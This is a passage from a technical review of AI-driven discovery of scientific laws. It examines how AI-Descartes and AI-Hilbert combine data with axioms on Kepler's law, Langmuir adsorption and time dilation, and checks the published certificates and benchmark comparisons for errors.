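| With exoplanets | √(0.1319d³/m1) | 0.082 | 0.0052 | 0.0052 | d |
| With exoplanets | √(m1²m2³/d + 0.1319d³/m1) | 0.164 | 0.110 | above 550 | none |
| With exoplanets | √((1 − 0.7362m1)d³/2) | 0.470 | 0.469 | 0.469 | d |
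| Binary stars | 1/(d²m1²) + 1/(dm2²) − m1³m2² + √(0.4787d³/m2 + d²m2²) | 0.0015 | 0.0050 | timeout | none |
| Binary stars | (√(d³) + m1³m2/√d) / √(m1 + m2) | 0.0031 | 0.0031 | timeout | none |
| Binary stars | √(d³/(0.9967m1 + m2)) | 0.0053 | 0.0008 | 0.0020 | m1, m2, d |

For the binary stars, the formulas with lower data error have higher reasoning error. The longest formula fits the measured periods best but is furthest from the theory. With so few data points, a complicated formula can fit the measurement errors as well as the law. The formula √(d³/(0.9967m1 + m2)) fits worst of the three, but it is nearly Kepler's law, with masses in multiples of the sun's and the period in years. Its denominator is almost the sum of the masses, so its error stays below 0.2% whatever the masses are.

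The solar-system formula √(0.1319d³) is accurate for the planets but does not include mass. This makes no difference as long as every orbit is around the sun. The heaviest pair in the binary-star data has a combined mass of 5.03 suns and a measured period of 675.5 years. For this pair, √(0.1319d³) predicts about 1,500 years, while the binary-star formula predicts 672. The dependence test can detect this omission without any binary-star data, because the axioms imply how the period changes with the mass of the star.

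According to the published results, the solar-system formula also fails the test for the planet's mass m2, which is hard to reconcile with the definition. Extending the range from one Jupiter mass to ten adds at most about 1% to the total mass. This shortens the true period by half a percent and brings it closer to the formula's prediction.

A formula can also fail badly inside the observed ranges. The formula √(m1²m2³/d + 0.1319d³/m1) has a largest data error of 16%. Its extra term, m1²m2³/d, is very small for most of the planets and slightly improves the prediction for Jupiter. But the region S also includes a planet of Jupiter's mass orbiting a star like the sun at 0.0111 astronomical units, the distance of the innermost exoplanet. For that planet, the axioms give a period of about ten hours, while the formula gives 26 years. The published error is "above 550", but the error at this point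 is about 22,000.

Comparing the two kinds of error can also reveal problems in the data. The formula √(0.1319d³/m1) differs from one exoplanet's measured period by 8%, but it is within about half a percent of the theory at every data point. If the theory is right, most of that 8% comes from the measurements. Cornelio and colleagues propose estimating the error in the data from the difference between the two errors, which would help identify formulas that fit the measurements too closely.

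They describe the result as a rediscovery of Kepler's third law, but the prover did not derive any of the nine formulas. The experiment shows that reasoning errors can identify a good approximation when a bad one has a lower data error.

### Langmuir's law and its unknown constants

The only constants in Kepler's axioms are G and π, whose values are known. Axioms L1–L5 do not fix the values of S0, k_ads and k_des, so they allow a family of curves rather than a single f_B from which to compute a distance. Cornelio and colleagues report no reasoning errors for this experiment and test only whether the form of each formula can be derived.

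With unknown constants in place of the fitted numbers, p/(0.00927p + 0.0759) becomes p/(c1 · p + c2), and the prover receives the statement

there are c1 > 0 and c2 > 0 such that, for all p, q, S, S_a, r_ads and r_des, the axioms imply q = p/(c1 · p + c2)

The constants c1 and c2 are existentially quantified, which means the statement is true if suitable values exist. Because the constants come before "for all p and q", they may depend on S0, k_ads and k_des but must stay the same at every pressure. If the order were reversed, one could choose new constants at every pressure, and a useless formula could pass. KeYmaera X proved the statement without providing the constants. Cornelio and colleagues found c1 = 1/S0 and c2 = k_des/(k_ads · S0) by hand.

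The prover tested 14 formulas this way, seven for methane on mica and seven for isobutane on silicalite. It derived two of them, one for each material and both in Langmuir's form, and refuted three. King describes the system as able to prove a formula, show that it is inconsistent with the theory or measure its distance from a derivable one, but the prover timed out on the other nine formulas without producing any of these results.

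The three refuted formulas are close to derivable:

| Refuted formula | Material | Largest data error | Number that would have to be zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8.86p + 13.9) / (0.0787p + 1) | Methane | 4.7% | 13.9 |
| p² / (0.00895p² + 0.0934p − 0.0860) | Methane | 5.0% | 0.0860 |
| (p + 3) / (0.584p + 4.01) | Isobutane | 10.1% | 3 |

Setting the number in the last column to zero turns each formula into Langmuir's. Cornelio and colleagues call their conditions on the constants "non-negativity constraints" but write them as c > 0, which excludes zero. If they had allowed zero, all three forms would have been derivable, so the refutations depend on the choice of > over ≥. The refutations are still useful, since the fitted numbers are not zero and two of these formulas predict gas on the surface at zero pressure.

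One of the formulas on which the prover timed out was (p² + 2p − 1)/(0.00888p² + 0.118p), which fits the methane data better than the derivable formula. Its numerator is negative for pressures below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. At p = 0.1 it predicts a loading of −66, while the derivable formula predicts 1.3. Langmuir measured only at higher pressures, so the problem does not show up in the data. Cornelio and colleagues write that this formula is not derivable, although the prover never reached that conclusion. They are right, because the axioms require a positive loading at every positive pressure, and the formula is negative at low enough pressures whatever positive constants replace the fitted ones.

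Two other timeouts were formulas for isobutane that have the form of the two-site law, the version of Langmuir's theory for a surface with two kinds of site:

(c1 · p² + c2 · p) / (p² + c3 · p + c4)

KeYmaera X could prove the two-site law when Cornelio and colleagues wrote it with the theory's own constants. When they asked whether four suitable constants exist, it ran out of time. They then derived the form by hand. Let the two kinds of site have capacities S1 and S2 and adsorption strengths K1 and K2. Adding the two Langmuir terms over a common denominator gives

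c1 = S1 + S2, c2 = (S1 · K1 + S2 · K2)/(K1 · K2), c3 = (K1 + K2)/(K1 · K2), c4 = 1/(K1 · K2)

### What a proof of the form leaves open

KeYmaera X derived p/(c1 · p + c2), and this proof applies to both p/(0.00927p + 0.0759) and p/(5p + 300), although the second formula fits none of Langmuir's data. Any positive c1 and c2 correspond to possible values of S0 and K, so both formulas are consistent with the theory, and choosing between them requires the data.

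Cornelio and colleagues wrote background theories for five of the Feynman formulas and ran the whole system on them. The prover derived the form of all five, but only qvB/p could be derived exactly as the search had found it. For the other four, they had to replace a fitted number with an unknown constant. In one case, the search had found 0.5022 · q · v · r, but the theory gives q · v · r/2. The proof covers c · q · v · r, where c is the unknown constant, so it would also cover 0.6 · q · v · r.

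A derivable form can even include curves that are inconsistent with the theory. For example, the formula (p² + p)/(p² + p + 1) has the two-site form with positive constants, but matching it to the theory requires K1 + K2 = 1 and K1 · K2 = 1, which no two real numbers satisfy. The prover tested whether every two-site surface has a formula of this form, and the result does not guarantee the converse.

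The two fitted isobutane formulas pass this extra test, so both describe possible surfaces. Solving the equations for (1.74p² + 7.61p)/(p² + 9.29p + 0.129) gives adsorption strengths of about 72 and 0.11, with capacities of 0.82 and 0.92. For (4.78p² + 26.6p)/(2.71p² + 30.4p + 1), the strengths are about 30 and 0.09, with capacities of 0.87 and 0.89. The strengths for the stronger kind of site differ by more than a factor of two, which is why the formulas' predictions differ so much at the lowest pressures, as the first section showed.

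Extra constants also make a form easier to derive. The one-site axioms L1–L5 imply the four-constant form above, even though they say nothing about a second kind of site. One can choose the constants so that the numerator and denominator share a factor:

(100p² + 100p)/(p² + 11p + 10) = 100p(p + 1)/((p + 10)(p + 1)) = 100p/(p + 10)

This is an ordinary Langmuir curve. A proof that a form is derivable is therefore stronger evidence for a formula with two constants than for one with four. For the four-constant formula, it is worth checking whether the fitted values, and not just some possible values, agree with the axioms.

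### Limits of the prover

The questions that timed out in the Langmuir experiment involve only arithmetic and inequalities over the real numbers, and the logician Alfred Tarski found a procedure that decides all such questions. So the timeouts don't come from the general limit that Cornelio and colleagues point out, that no procedure can settle every question in the logic they use. The difficulty is that the running time can grow extremely fast with the number of variables. Running time is also hard to predict. According to Cornelio and colleagues, the prover sometimes solves large problems and struggles with smaller ones.

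KeYmaera X handles differential equations in time but not in space, which excludes the usual laws of heat flow and fluid motion. It also gave Cornelio and colleagues only a final answer, without the steps of the proof, so a reader must trust the program or repeat the derivation.

A correct proof applies only to the axioms as entered. The input for the Kepler experiment sets π to 3.14, which gives the Earth a period of 0.3651. With more digits of π, the period is 0.3653 and the formula's reasoning error rises from 0.0052 to 0.0057. A sample input for the generalization error contains a larger mistake. It is meant for the solar-system formula √(0.1319d³), but its ranges come from the exoplanet data and include stars of 0.08 solar masses. The formula is off by 72% for such stars, so this input does not match the published error of 0.0052.

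The reasoning errors also depend on the assumption that the theory is complete. If K5 were missing, no axiom would connect orbital speed to gravity, and the axioms would allow any period. The prover could then not bound the error of any formula, however accurate. If an axiom is false, a small reasoning error may mean only that the formula shares the theory's mistake, as the derivable one-site formula for isobutane does. AI-Descartes does compare rival sets of axioms in an experiment on moving clocks, covered in a later section.

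### The preprint and the journal article

The 2021 preprint and the 2023 article report the same results for these experiments, but the article omits two footnotes that affect how to interpret them. Both versions place the artificial data point used in some of the adsorption runs at zero pressure and zero loading. According to one of the omitted footnotes, the point was at p = q = 0.001, because the search used negative powers of p, which are undefined at zero.

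The difference is visible in one of the isobutane formulas:

(0.226p² + 0.762p − 0.000762) / (0.131p² + p)

At p = 0.001 this gives a loading of about 0.0002, close to the artificial point. Below that pressure the loading becomes negative, and it falls to minus infinity as p goes to zero. From the article alone, it is hard to see how a point at exactly zero could have led to this formula.

According to the other footnote, KeYmaera X did not confirm within the time limit that the two isobutane formulas are equivalent to the two-site law. The article's results table still shows "timeout" for both, but its text presents the equivalence as a fact. The equivalence is correct, but it comes from the derivation by hand. The article improves on the preprint by adding that the unknown constants must not depend on p or q.

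## How can data and axioms shape a single search for a law?

AI-Descartes searches for formulas first and tests them against the axioms afterwards. *Evolving scientific discovery by unifying data and background knowledge with AI Hilbert* (Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues, 2024) introduces AI-Hilbert, a system that combines these steps in one optimisation problem, so both the measurements and the axioms influence the choice of law. When the law follows from the axioms, the solution also contains a proof.

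### Axioms and laws as polynomials

AI-Hilbert requires every axiom, and the law itself, to be a polynomial equation or inequality. Many laws with fractions or roots can be rewritten this way. For example, multiplying Langmuir's formula by its denominator gives

k_ads · p · (S0 − q) − k_des · q = 0

The axioms L1–L5 are already polynomials. With all terms on one side, they say that five expressions are zero:

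- h1 = S0 − S − S_a
- h2 = r_ads − k_ads · p · S
- h3 = r_des − k_des · S_a
- h4 = r_ads − r_des
- h5 = q − S_a

Langmuir's law is a combination of these five:

k_ads · p · (S0 − q) − k_des · q = k_ads · p · h1 − h2 + h3 + h4 − (k_ads · p + k_des) · h5

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because all the terms with S, S_a, r_ads and r_des cancel. Whenever the axioms hold, h1 to h5 are zero, so the left-hand side is also zero. The identity is therefore a certificate that the law can be derived from the axioms. The factors in front of the axioms, such as k_ads · p, are called multipliers, and finding them is the hard part. Unlike the derivation in the first section, this one involves no division, so it doesn't need to assume that any divisor is nonzero.

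Langmuir's law is not among the 17 laws in the published comparison of AI-Hilbert with other methods. Including it would be awkward because AI-Hilbert treats constants such as the speed of light as measured quantities, and nobody knows S0, k_ads and k_des in advance. If the system treated them as unmeasured, it would have to remove them from the law, but the axioms don't imply any equation that relates only p and q.

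### The optimisation problem

Let f be the unknown polynomial, so that the law is f = 0. AI-Hilbert chooses the coefficients of f to minimise

Σᵢ |f(xᵢ)| + λ · d(f)

The first term adds up the residuals, the amounts by which the measurements xᵢ fail to satisfy the equation. The second is the distance from f to the background theory, and the user sets its weight λ. If the theory consists of inequalities g₁ ≥ 0, …, g_k ≥ 0 and equations h₁ = 0, …, h_l = 0, the distance is

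d(f) = min ‖ f − (α₀ + Σᵢ αᵢgᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼhⱼ) ‖

The multipliers βⱼ can be any polynomials up to a chosen degree, while the αᵢ must be sums of squares. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. The coefficients of the terms containing the target variable must add up to 1, which rules out f = 0. Terms containing unmeasured variables must have a coefficient of zero. The user can also require d(f) to be exactly zero, which makes λ unnecessary.

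Neither the residual nor the distance d(f) in the objective measures errors in prediction. In Langmuir's law, the residual equals the error in the predicted loading multiplied by k_ads · p + k_des. With the constants fitted to the methane data, the same error in loading counts about 12 times as much at the highest pressure as at the lowest. AI-Descartes's reasoning error compares predictions, but d(f) compares coefficients, which change with the units. Measuring pressure in different units can therefore change the balance between data and theory.

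### When a certificate must exist

The form α₀ + Σ αᵢgᵢ + Σ βⱼhⱼ comes from a theorem called Putinar's Positivstellensatz. Consider the region where all the axioms hold. The theorem has two conditions:

- For some number R, the expression R − (x₁² + … + x_n²) can itself be written in this form. This is the Archimedean property, and it implies that the region is bounded.
- f is strictly positive everywhere in the region.

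If both hold, f can be written in this form. The converse needs neither condition, since anything of this form is at least zero wherever the axioms hold. A certificate is therefore always a valid proof, and the conditions are needed only to guarantee that one exists. The theorem puts no limit on the degree of the multipliers, so a failed search up to degree 6, for example, does not show that f is underivable.

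Cory-Wright and colleagues state the theorem for f ≥ 0 instead of f > 0, which is too strong. For example, take the single axiom −x² ≥ 0, which holds only at x = 0. The polynomial f = x is zero there, so it satisfies f ≥ 0, but it has no certificate. We would need x = α₀ − α₁x², or α₀ = x + α₁x². Near zero, the right-hand side has the same sign as x, so it is negative for small negative x, which a sum of squares can't be. The slightly larger polynomial x + 1 is strictly positive at x = 0, and it does have a certificate:

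x + 1 = (1 + x/2)² + (1/4) · (−x²)

The Archimedean property also fails for many scientific theories. Kepler's axioms, for example, allow orbits of any size. Cory-Wright and colleagues note in their 2023 preprint that the user can fix this by adding an upper bound on the variables as an axiom.

A further problem arises when the law is an equation. A certificate that contains sums of squares proves only f ≥ 0, so proving f = 0 requires a second certificate for −f. The distance d(f) as defined above does not check for this second certificate. For instance, f = (x − 5)² has distance zero from every theory, because α₀ can equal f, but most theories do not imply x = 5. The problem disappears if the axioms are all equations and the αᵢ are left out.

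### Linear and semidefinite problems

When the axioms are all equations, the certificate is f = Σ βⱼhⱼ. The axioms hⱼ are known, and the coefficients of f and of the βⱼ are unknown. The two sides are equal when the coefficients of every monomial (a product of powers, such as x²y) match, so each monomial gives one equation. These equations are linear in the unknowns because the hⱼ are known. If d(f) must be zero, the search is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve with millions of unknowns.

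Inequalities make the problem harder because their multipliers must be sums of squares. The polynomial ax² + 2bx + c is a sum of squares exactly when a ≥ 0, c ≥ 0 and ac ≥ b². The last condition multiplies unknowns together, so it isn't linear. The three conditions together are equivalent to the matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c) being positive semidefinite, and larger polynomials lead to the same condition on larger matrices. This makes the search a semidefinite programme. Writing a strict inequality such as m > 0 as the equation m · t² = 1, with an extra variable t, can avoid this step.

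### A small example

In their supplement, Cory-Wright and colleagues demonstrate the method on two axioms:

h1 = x² + y² − 2 = 0 and h2 = y − x³ = 0

The only real solutions are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so x = y is true whenever the axioms hold. The aim is to find this law using up to four data points: (0.5, 0.5), (−2, −2), (3, 3) and (−3, −3). The polynomial f can have degree at most 3. One version of the problem adds a sparsity term, which penalises the total size of the coefficients and so favours polynomials with few terms.

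| Information used | Points needed | Polynomial found |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms, data and sparsity term | 1 | a multiple of x − y |
| Axioms and data | 2 | (x − y)(xy − y² + 4) |
| Data only | 4 | x³ − y³ |

Along the line x = y, f becomes a cubic in one variable, which explains the last two rows. A nonzero cubic has at most three zeros, so four data points force f to be zero along the whole line, which makes it a multiple of x − y. The axioms already make f zero at their two solutions, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so two data points are enough. With one data point and no sparsity term, the program returned 4x³ − x² − y² − 4y + 2, which is zero at (0.5, 0.5) and at both solutions but not along the rest of the line.

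The data here do not satisfy the axioms. At (3, 3), for instance, x² + y² is 18 instead of 2. The example shows how the calculation works, but a real theory should agree with its data.

The supplement gives x − y as the answer for one data point, but the program cannot return exactly this polynomial. To see why, substitute y = x³ into the first axiom:

x⁶ + x² − 2 = (x² − 1)(x⁴ + x² + 2) = 0

The factor x² − 1 gives the two real solutions, and x⁴ + x² + 2 gives four complex ones. Any combination β₁h1 + β₂h2 is zero at all six. But x = y = x³ would require x = 0 or x² = 1, which is false at the complex solutions, so x − y is not zero there and can't be a combination of the axioms. A multiple of it can:

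(x − y)(1 + x(x + y)/2) = −(x/2) · h1 − h2

The second factor on the left equals 2 at both real solutions, so this identity implies x = y there. Elsewhere the equation is weaker than x = y, since it also holds at points such as x = 1, y = −3. The polynomial found from two points has the same problem at x = 3, y = 4. The supplement misprints that polynomial's second factor as (x − y)² + 4, which is never zero, and this obscures the problem.

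Derivability by this linear test is therefore narrower than truth. It never accepts a false consequence of the axioms, but it can miss a true one, because it takes no account of the fact that measured quantities are real numbers. Squares can supply the missing information:

(x − y)² · (1/2 + x²/2 + (x + y)²/4) = ((y² − x²)/4) · h1 + (y − x) · h2

When the axioms hold, the right-hand side is zero. For real numbers the second factor on the left is at least 1/2, so x − y must be zero.

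### Laws derived from axioms alone

AI-Hilbert needs no data if the axioms are complete. Cory-Wright and colleagues first show this with the Hagen–Poiseuille equation, which gives the speed u of a fluid flowing smoothly through a pipe at a distance r from the centre. The pipe has radius R and length L, the fluid has viscosity μ, and the pressure drops by Δp along the pipe. The unmeasured quantities are the pressure gradient p′ and two constants, c0 and c2.

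| Axiom | Meaning | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| u − c0 − c2 · r² = 0 | The speed is quadratic in r | 4rLμ |
| 4c2 · μ · r − r · p′ = 0 | Simplified law of fluid motion | L(r² − R²) |
| c0 + c2 · R² = 0 | The fluid is at rest at the wall | 4rLμ |
| L · p′ + Δp = 0 | The pressure falls steadily | r(r² − R²) |

Multiplying each axiom by its multiplier and adding the results gives 4rLμu − r · Δp · (R² − r²) = 0, which rearranges to u = Δp · (R² − r²)/(4Lμ). The original law of fluid motion is a differential equation. Cory-Wright and colleagues turned it into a polynomial before the search began by assuming a quadratic expression for the speed and having the software differentiate that expression, so the axioms already contained much of the answer.

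Their largest example is the power P carried away by gravitational waves when two masses m1 and m2 orbit each other at a distance r:

P = −32G⁴ · (m1 · m2)² · (m1 + m2) / (5c⁵r⁵)

AI Feynman, which combines neural networks with rules of thumb from physics, and an older program called Eureqa had both failed to find this law from data. AI-Hilbert derived it from Kepler's third law, a formula for the power from general relativity, and the identity cos² + sin² = 1. The multipliers had degrees up to 20. Nine variables have about ten million monomials up to that degree, and Cory-Wright and colleagues reduced these to 416,392 by limiting the exponent of each variable. On a computing system with 640 GB of memory, writing the problem to memory took four hours and solving it took under seven seconds.

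The last step is short by hand, because the relativity formula contains ω⁶, where ω is the orbital frequency, and Kepler's law lets us replace ω² with G(m1 + m2)/r³. A certificate has to justify this substitution by multiplication alone, using the identity a³ − b³ = (a − b)(a² + ab + b²), where a is ω²r³ and b is G(m1 + m2). Even a simple substitution therefore produces high-degree multipliers.

AI-Hilbert can also find inequalities. Suppose A, B and C are random quantities that each equal 1 or −1. At least two of them must be equal, so

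P(A = B) + P(A = C) + P(B = C) ≥ 1

This is one of the Bell inequalities from quantum physics. AI-Hilbert took the probabilities of the eight possible outcomes as variables and found that the largest lower bound is 1. Its certificate shows that the left-hand side equals 1 plus twice the probability that all three quantities are equal. It proved a bound of 4 the same way for a more complicated Bell inequality with six quantities. The proofs are correct, but experiments violate Bell inequalities because the proofs rest on a false premise, that a single probability distribution describes all the quantities together.

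Every sum of squares in the certificates printed in the article is a constant, so the semidefinite version of the method is largely untested in these examples.

### Checking what the program returns

The Hagen–Poiseuille certificate is correct when multiplied out, but the one for Kepler's third law fails as printed. The multiplier of the axiom F_c − F_g = 0 has the wrong sign, so the two unmeasured forces do not cancel. Reversing the sign corrects the certificate.

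The law itself may also need some work. Any multiple of a derivable law is derivable, so the output can contain unnecessary factors. One example is Compton scattering, in which light changes wavelength from λ1 to λ2 when an electron of mass m deflects it by an angle θ. AI-Hilbert returned a polynomial equivalent to

(λ2 − λ1) · h · m · c³ · (1 + cos θ) = h²c² · (1 − cos² θ)

where h is Planck's constant. Dividing by the common factor 1 + cos θ gives the textbook law. Without that division, both sides are zero when the light bounces straight back (θ = 180°), so the equation allows any change of wavelength at the angle where the true change is greatest. The axioms imply the law without this factor, as a derivation by hand shows.

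Another output, for a collision between two particles, was

−1.33m_c⁴c⁶ + 5.33m²m_c²c⁶ + 9.48m⁴c⁶ = 0

where m is the mass of each particle before the collision and m_c is the mass of the combined particle. The equation has two solutions, m_c² = 16m²/3 and m_c² = −4m²/3, and a person has to discard the negative one. The coefficients are also rounded, since the solver works with limited precision. An exact proof requires replacing them with exact fractions and checking the identity again.

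### How much data an axiom replaces

Cory-Wright and colleagues measured the trade-off between data and theory using Kepler's third law. They generated noiseless data by drawing masses and distances at random from the ranges in the exoplanet data, then removed axioms and counted how many data points AI-Hilbert needed to recover the law.

| Axioms supplied | Points needed |
|---|---|
| All five | 0 |
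| All except the centre-of-mass axiom, m1 · d1 = m2 · d2 | 46 |
| None | 71 |

With enough data points, AI-Hilbert recovered the law exactly, and with fewer it returned a different polynomial. The wrong polynomials still had a total error below 0.00001 on the training data, so a good fit did not mean the law was correct.

Some axioms matter more than others. Without the centre-of-mass axiom, the search needed 46 more data points, while removing the other four as well added only another 25. Cory-Wright and colleagues explain that the product of the missing axiom and its multiplier is about as complicated as Kepler's law itself. They report no results for removing a different axiom or for noisy data, so it is unclear how well these numbers apply to other problems. The numbers are also specific to this type of search, which considers polynomials of degree 4 in five variables, with up to 126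 terms. AI-Descartes needed only a few binary stars to come close to Kepler's law, because it considers a much smaller set of short formulas.

The general argument is that each axiom shrinks the set of candidate laws, so adding one can never increase the amount of data needed. The supplement supports this with known results from statistics. For example, filling in a large n × n table from a sample of its entries is impossible without some assumption about its structure. If the table has a fixed low rank r, meaning every row is a mixture of the same r rows, a number of entries proportional to n · r · log n is enough. The argument depends on the axioms being true, since a false axiom can exclude the correct law.

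### Comparison with other methods

The supplement compares AI-Hilbert with four other programs on 17 laws. AI-Hilbert recovered all 17, though for two of them it had to treat some unmeasured variables as measured. If we count formulas that were right except for the values of their constants, the search part of AI-Descartes recovered 12, PySR 10, the Bayesian Machine Scientist 9 and AI Feynman 7.

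These numbers are weak evidence of which program searches better, because AI-Hilbert received the axioms as well as data, while the other four programs received only data, typically ten points with 1% noise. Many of AI-Hilbert's laws followed from the axioms alone. Cory-Wright and colleagues also did not run the reasoning part of AI-Descartes, and one of the 17 tasks was a Bell inequality, which the other programs can't express. The comparison does show how much a complete and correct theory helps.

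In *SynPAT*, Srivastava, Lenchner and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on theories that were new to every program. They generated random sets of four to six axioms with consistent units, derived a law from each set, and produced 1,000 data points that satisfy the law. The table shows how many of the 36 laws each program recovered, with noise given as a percentage of each variable's average. GPG is another genetic program.

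| Program | No noise | 0.1% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Hilbert, with the axioms | 23 | 17 | 8 |
| AI Feynman | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| PySR | 15 | 9 | 1 |
| GPG | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| Bayesian Machine Scientist | 10 | 5 | 3 |

AI-Hilbert did best at every noise level, but it missed 13 laws even with perfect data and correct axioms. Problem size is part of the reason, since it solved all nine noiseless problems with six variables but only four of the nine that had nine variables. Srivastava and colleagues stopped it after two hours and counted unfinished runs as failures. The programs also ran on different computers, so the comparison is rough.

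The drop with noise is more surprising, because the axioms imply the law without any data. Srivastava and colleagues derived the laws by computing a Gröbner basis, a standard algebraic method for eliminating unwanted variables from polynomial equations. The drop may occur because AI-Hilbert balances the two terms of its objective, so noisy data can pull the answer away from the theory. Exact elimination avoids this problem when the theory is complete and made of equations. But its running time can grow extremely fast with the number of variables, and it cannot use data when an axiom is missing.

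### Limits and later work

Cory-Wright and colleagues report that AI-Hilbert could not handle problems with more than 15 variables and certificates of degree 20 or higher. They attribute this to the semidefinite solver, which has to invert very large matrices. A general sum of squares of degree 20 in 15 variables involves a matrix with about 3.3 million rows. If the degree is fixed, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of variables, but at degree 20 that growth is still steep. The user has to guess a sufficient degree, and Cory-Wright and colleagues recommend starting low and raising it step by step, which also favours simple laws. They suggest several ways to shrink the problem, such as leaving out monomials that cannot appear in a sum of squares.

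The restriction to polynomials excludes derivatives, integrals and limits, and so excludes the usual form of most laws of motion, heat and fluids. There are partial workarounds. Variables s and c can represent the sine and cosine of an angle, with the axiom s² + c² = 1. For a law about radiation, Cory-Wright and colleagues supplied the value of an integral as an axiom. The theories of Srivastava and colleagues contain derivatives such as dx/dt, but the algebra treats each one as a separate variable. No axiom defines dx/dt as the rate of change of x, so the search cannot find a law that depends on this connection.

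A follow-up system, AI-Noether, starts from a law that the axioms do not imply and looks for the missing axioms. It is also limited to polynomials, and *Bridging the Gap Between Scientific Laws Derived by AI Systems* (2025), which introduced it, leaves differential equations to future work. According to Kahlmeyer and colleagues, AI-Newton (2025) needs no background theory and defines concepts such as mass and energy itself by looking for quantities that stay constant in the data.

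## What happens when the axioms are wrong, contradictory or missing?

The proofs in the last two sections are only as reliable as their axioms. If the theory lacks an axiom that a true law depends on, the law may have no proof. A false axiom may make a false law provable, and axioms that contradict each other make every law provable, whether true or false.

### Why contradictory axioms prove everything

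Suppose someone adds a sixth axiom to Langmuir's five, which makes the loading one unit higher than the number of occupied sites. The theory then contains both

h = q − S_a = 0 and g = q − S_a − 1 = 0

No values satisfy both equations, and subtracting one from the other gives h − g = 1. Now take any polynomial f, such as q − 5p. Because h − g = 1,

f = f · h − f · g

The right-hand side is a sum of axioms times multipliers, so it is a certificate in AI-Hilbert's sense. It proves q = 5p, and setting f = q − 6p gives a proof of q = 6p. The algebra is correct in both cases, but since every formula has such a certificate, having one is no evidence that a formula is true.

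Cory-Wright and colleagues point out that when the axioms contradict each other in AI-Hilbert, the distance from the background theory falls to zero for every formula, so the theory no longer influences the choice of law.

Their remedy is to give each axiom an on/off switch and to cap the number that can be on. An axiom that is off must have a multiplier of zero. The program chooses the switches, the multipliers and the law together, favouring sets of axioms whose consequences fit the data. The switches make the problem much harder in the worst case, since 20 axioms have about a million subsets.

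A cap does not remove the contradiction by itself. With a cap of five, the program can still use both h and g, and any formula follows from these two axioms, including the one that fits the data best. Cory-Wright and colleagues argue that a heavy penalty for poor fit will make the program select correct axioms, but the penalty doesn't steer the program away from contradictory axioms, because they don't cause a poor fit. The user may also have to forbid particular combinations, as in the next example.

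### Two theories of a moving clock

According to Einstein's theory of relativity, a moving clock runs more slowly than a clock at rest. If f0 is the frequency of the clock at rest and f is the frequency of one moving at speed v, then

f / f0 = √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. The standard derivation uses an imaginary clock that ticks each time a pulse of light has travelled to a mirror and back. The mirror is at distance d, and the time between ticks is T0 at rest and T in motion. When the clock moves sideways, the light follows a slanted path of length L in each direction.

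- R1, clock at rest: c · T0 = 2d
- R2, moving clock: c · T = 2L
- R3, slanted path: L² = d² + (v · T/2)²
- R4, frequency at rest: f0 = 1/T0
- R5, frequency in motion: f = 1/T

R2 and R3 give c²T² = 4d² + v²T². By R1, 4d² = c²T0², so T²(c² − v²) = c²T0². Using R4 and R5 to convert the times to frequencies then gives Einstein's formula.

R2 contains the surprising assumption, that light from a moving source still travels at speed c. A ball thrown sideways from a moving train keeps the train's speed as well as its own. If light did the same, its speed along the slanted path would be √(c² + v²), and R2 would become

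- N2, "Newtonian" light: √(c² + v²) · T = 2L

With N2 in place of R2, the terms in v cancel and T = T0. The theory contains no contradiction, and it implies that moving clocks keep the same time as clocks at rest.

Cornelio and colleagues gave AI-Descartes seven atomic-clock measurements by Chou and colleagues, taken at speeds from 0.55 to 36.22 metres per second. At the highest speed, the moving clock ran slow by 7.36 parts in 10¹⁵. The search did not find Einstein's formula, and could hardly have done so, because at these speeds the formula differs from the simpler −v²/(2c²) by only about four parts in 10¹⁵ of the effect, while the measurements have errors of a percent or more.

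The table shows three of the formulas it did find. They give the relative change in frequency, (f − f0)/f0, in units of 10⁻¹⁵. The data error is the square root of the summed squared errors. The last column shows where the prover could confirm that each formula stays within 2% of Einstein's theory.

| Formula | Data error | Speeds with at most 2% reasoning error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.00563v² | 0.382 | 37 to 100,000,000 |
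| v/(1 + 0.00689v) − v | 0.315 | 37 to 38 |
| −0.00537v² · √(v + v²)/(v − 1) | 0.303 | 37 to 109 |

The formula −0.00563v² fits the data worst but stays close to the theory at speeds almost three million times higher than any in the data. Its constant should be 0.00556, so it is 1.3% too high at low speeds. At a third of the speed of light it is 1.6% too low, and at two thirds it is off by about 12%. A fourth formula stays within 2% up to 10,000,000 metres per second, but Cornelio and colleagues rule it out because it goes to infinity at v = 1.

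They then replaced R2 with N2. The prover confirmed that the new axioms are consistent with one another, but none of the fitted formulas came close to agreeing with them. At 36.22 metres per second, −0.00563v² gives −7.4, while the Newtonian theory implies zero. The formulas came from the data alone, so this disagreement counts against the theory. The system only compared the two theories, which people had to write.

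### Letting the data choose the axioms

Cory-Wright and colleagues gave AI-Hilbert the same data and all six axioms, R1 to R5 and N2. They capped the number of axioms at five and also required the program to drop either R2 or N2. In 6.04 seconds it dropped N2 and returned

c²f² − c²f0² + f0²v² = 0

which is Einstein's formula without the square root. (Two of the axioms contain misprints in the paper. The equation for R3 has a wrong sign, and the one for R4 has f instead of f0.)

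We can check the choice by hand. Without R2, the axioms give c²f² − c²f0² = 0. With f0 set to 1 and speeds in metres per second, the residuals at the seven measurements sum to about 3,114 for this equation and 142 for Einstein's, so the data clearly favour R2.

The extra requirement matters because it tells the program where the problem is. R2 and N2 together imply v²T² = 0, so they do not contradict each other outright, but they allow only clocks at rest. Together with R5, they imply v² = 0 and therefore also

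v² · (f² − f0²) = 0

The data satisfy this useless equation almost perfectly, because the two frequencies differ by less than one part in 10¹⁴. Its derivation uses only three axioms, so a cap of five axioms would allow it. The limit on the degree of the multipliers might exclude it, but a user should not rely on that.

In another experiment, Cory-Wright and colleagues used a fitted formula as the false axiom. To the five axioms for Kepler's third law, they added p² · m1 = 0.1319d³, which AI-Descartes had found for exoplanets. The formula leaves out the planet's mass m2, which hardly matters when the other body is a star. The data were four observations of binary stars, where both masses matter. With the units matched, the formula would overestimate the four periods by 28% to 44%.

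This time the program could use any of the axioms, up to a limit of five. It had to derive the law exactly from the axioms it kept while minimising the residuals on the four observations. It dropped the false formula and returned Kepler's law. Four observations were enough because they were needed only to identify which axiom to drop, whereas AI-Hilbert had needed 71 data points to find the law without any axioms.

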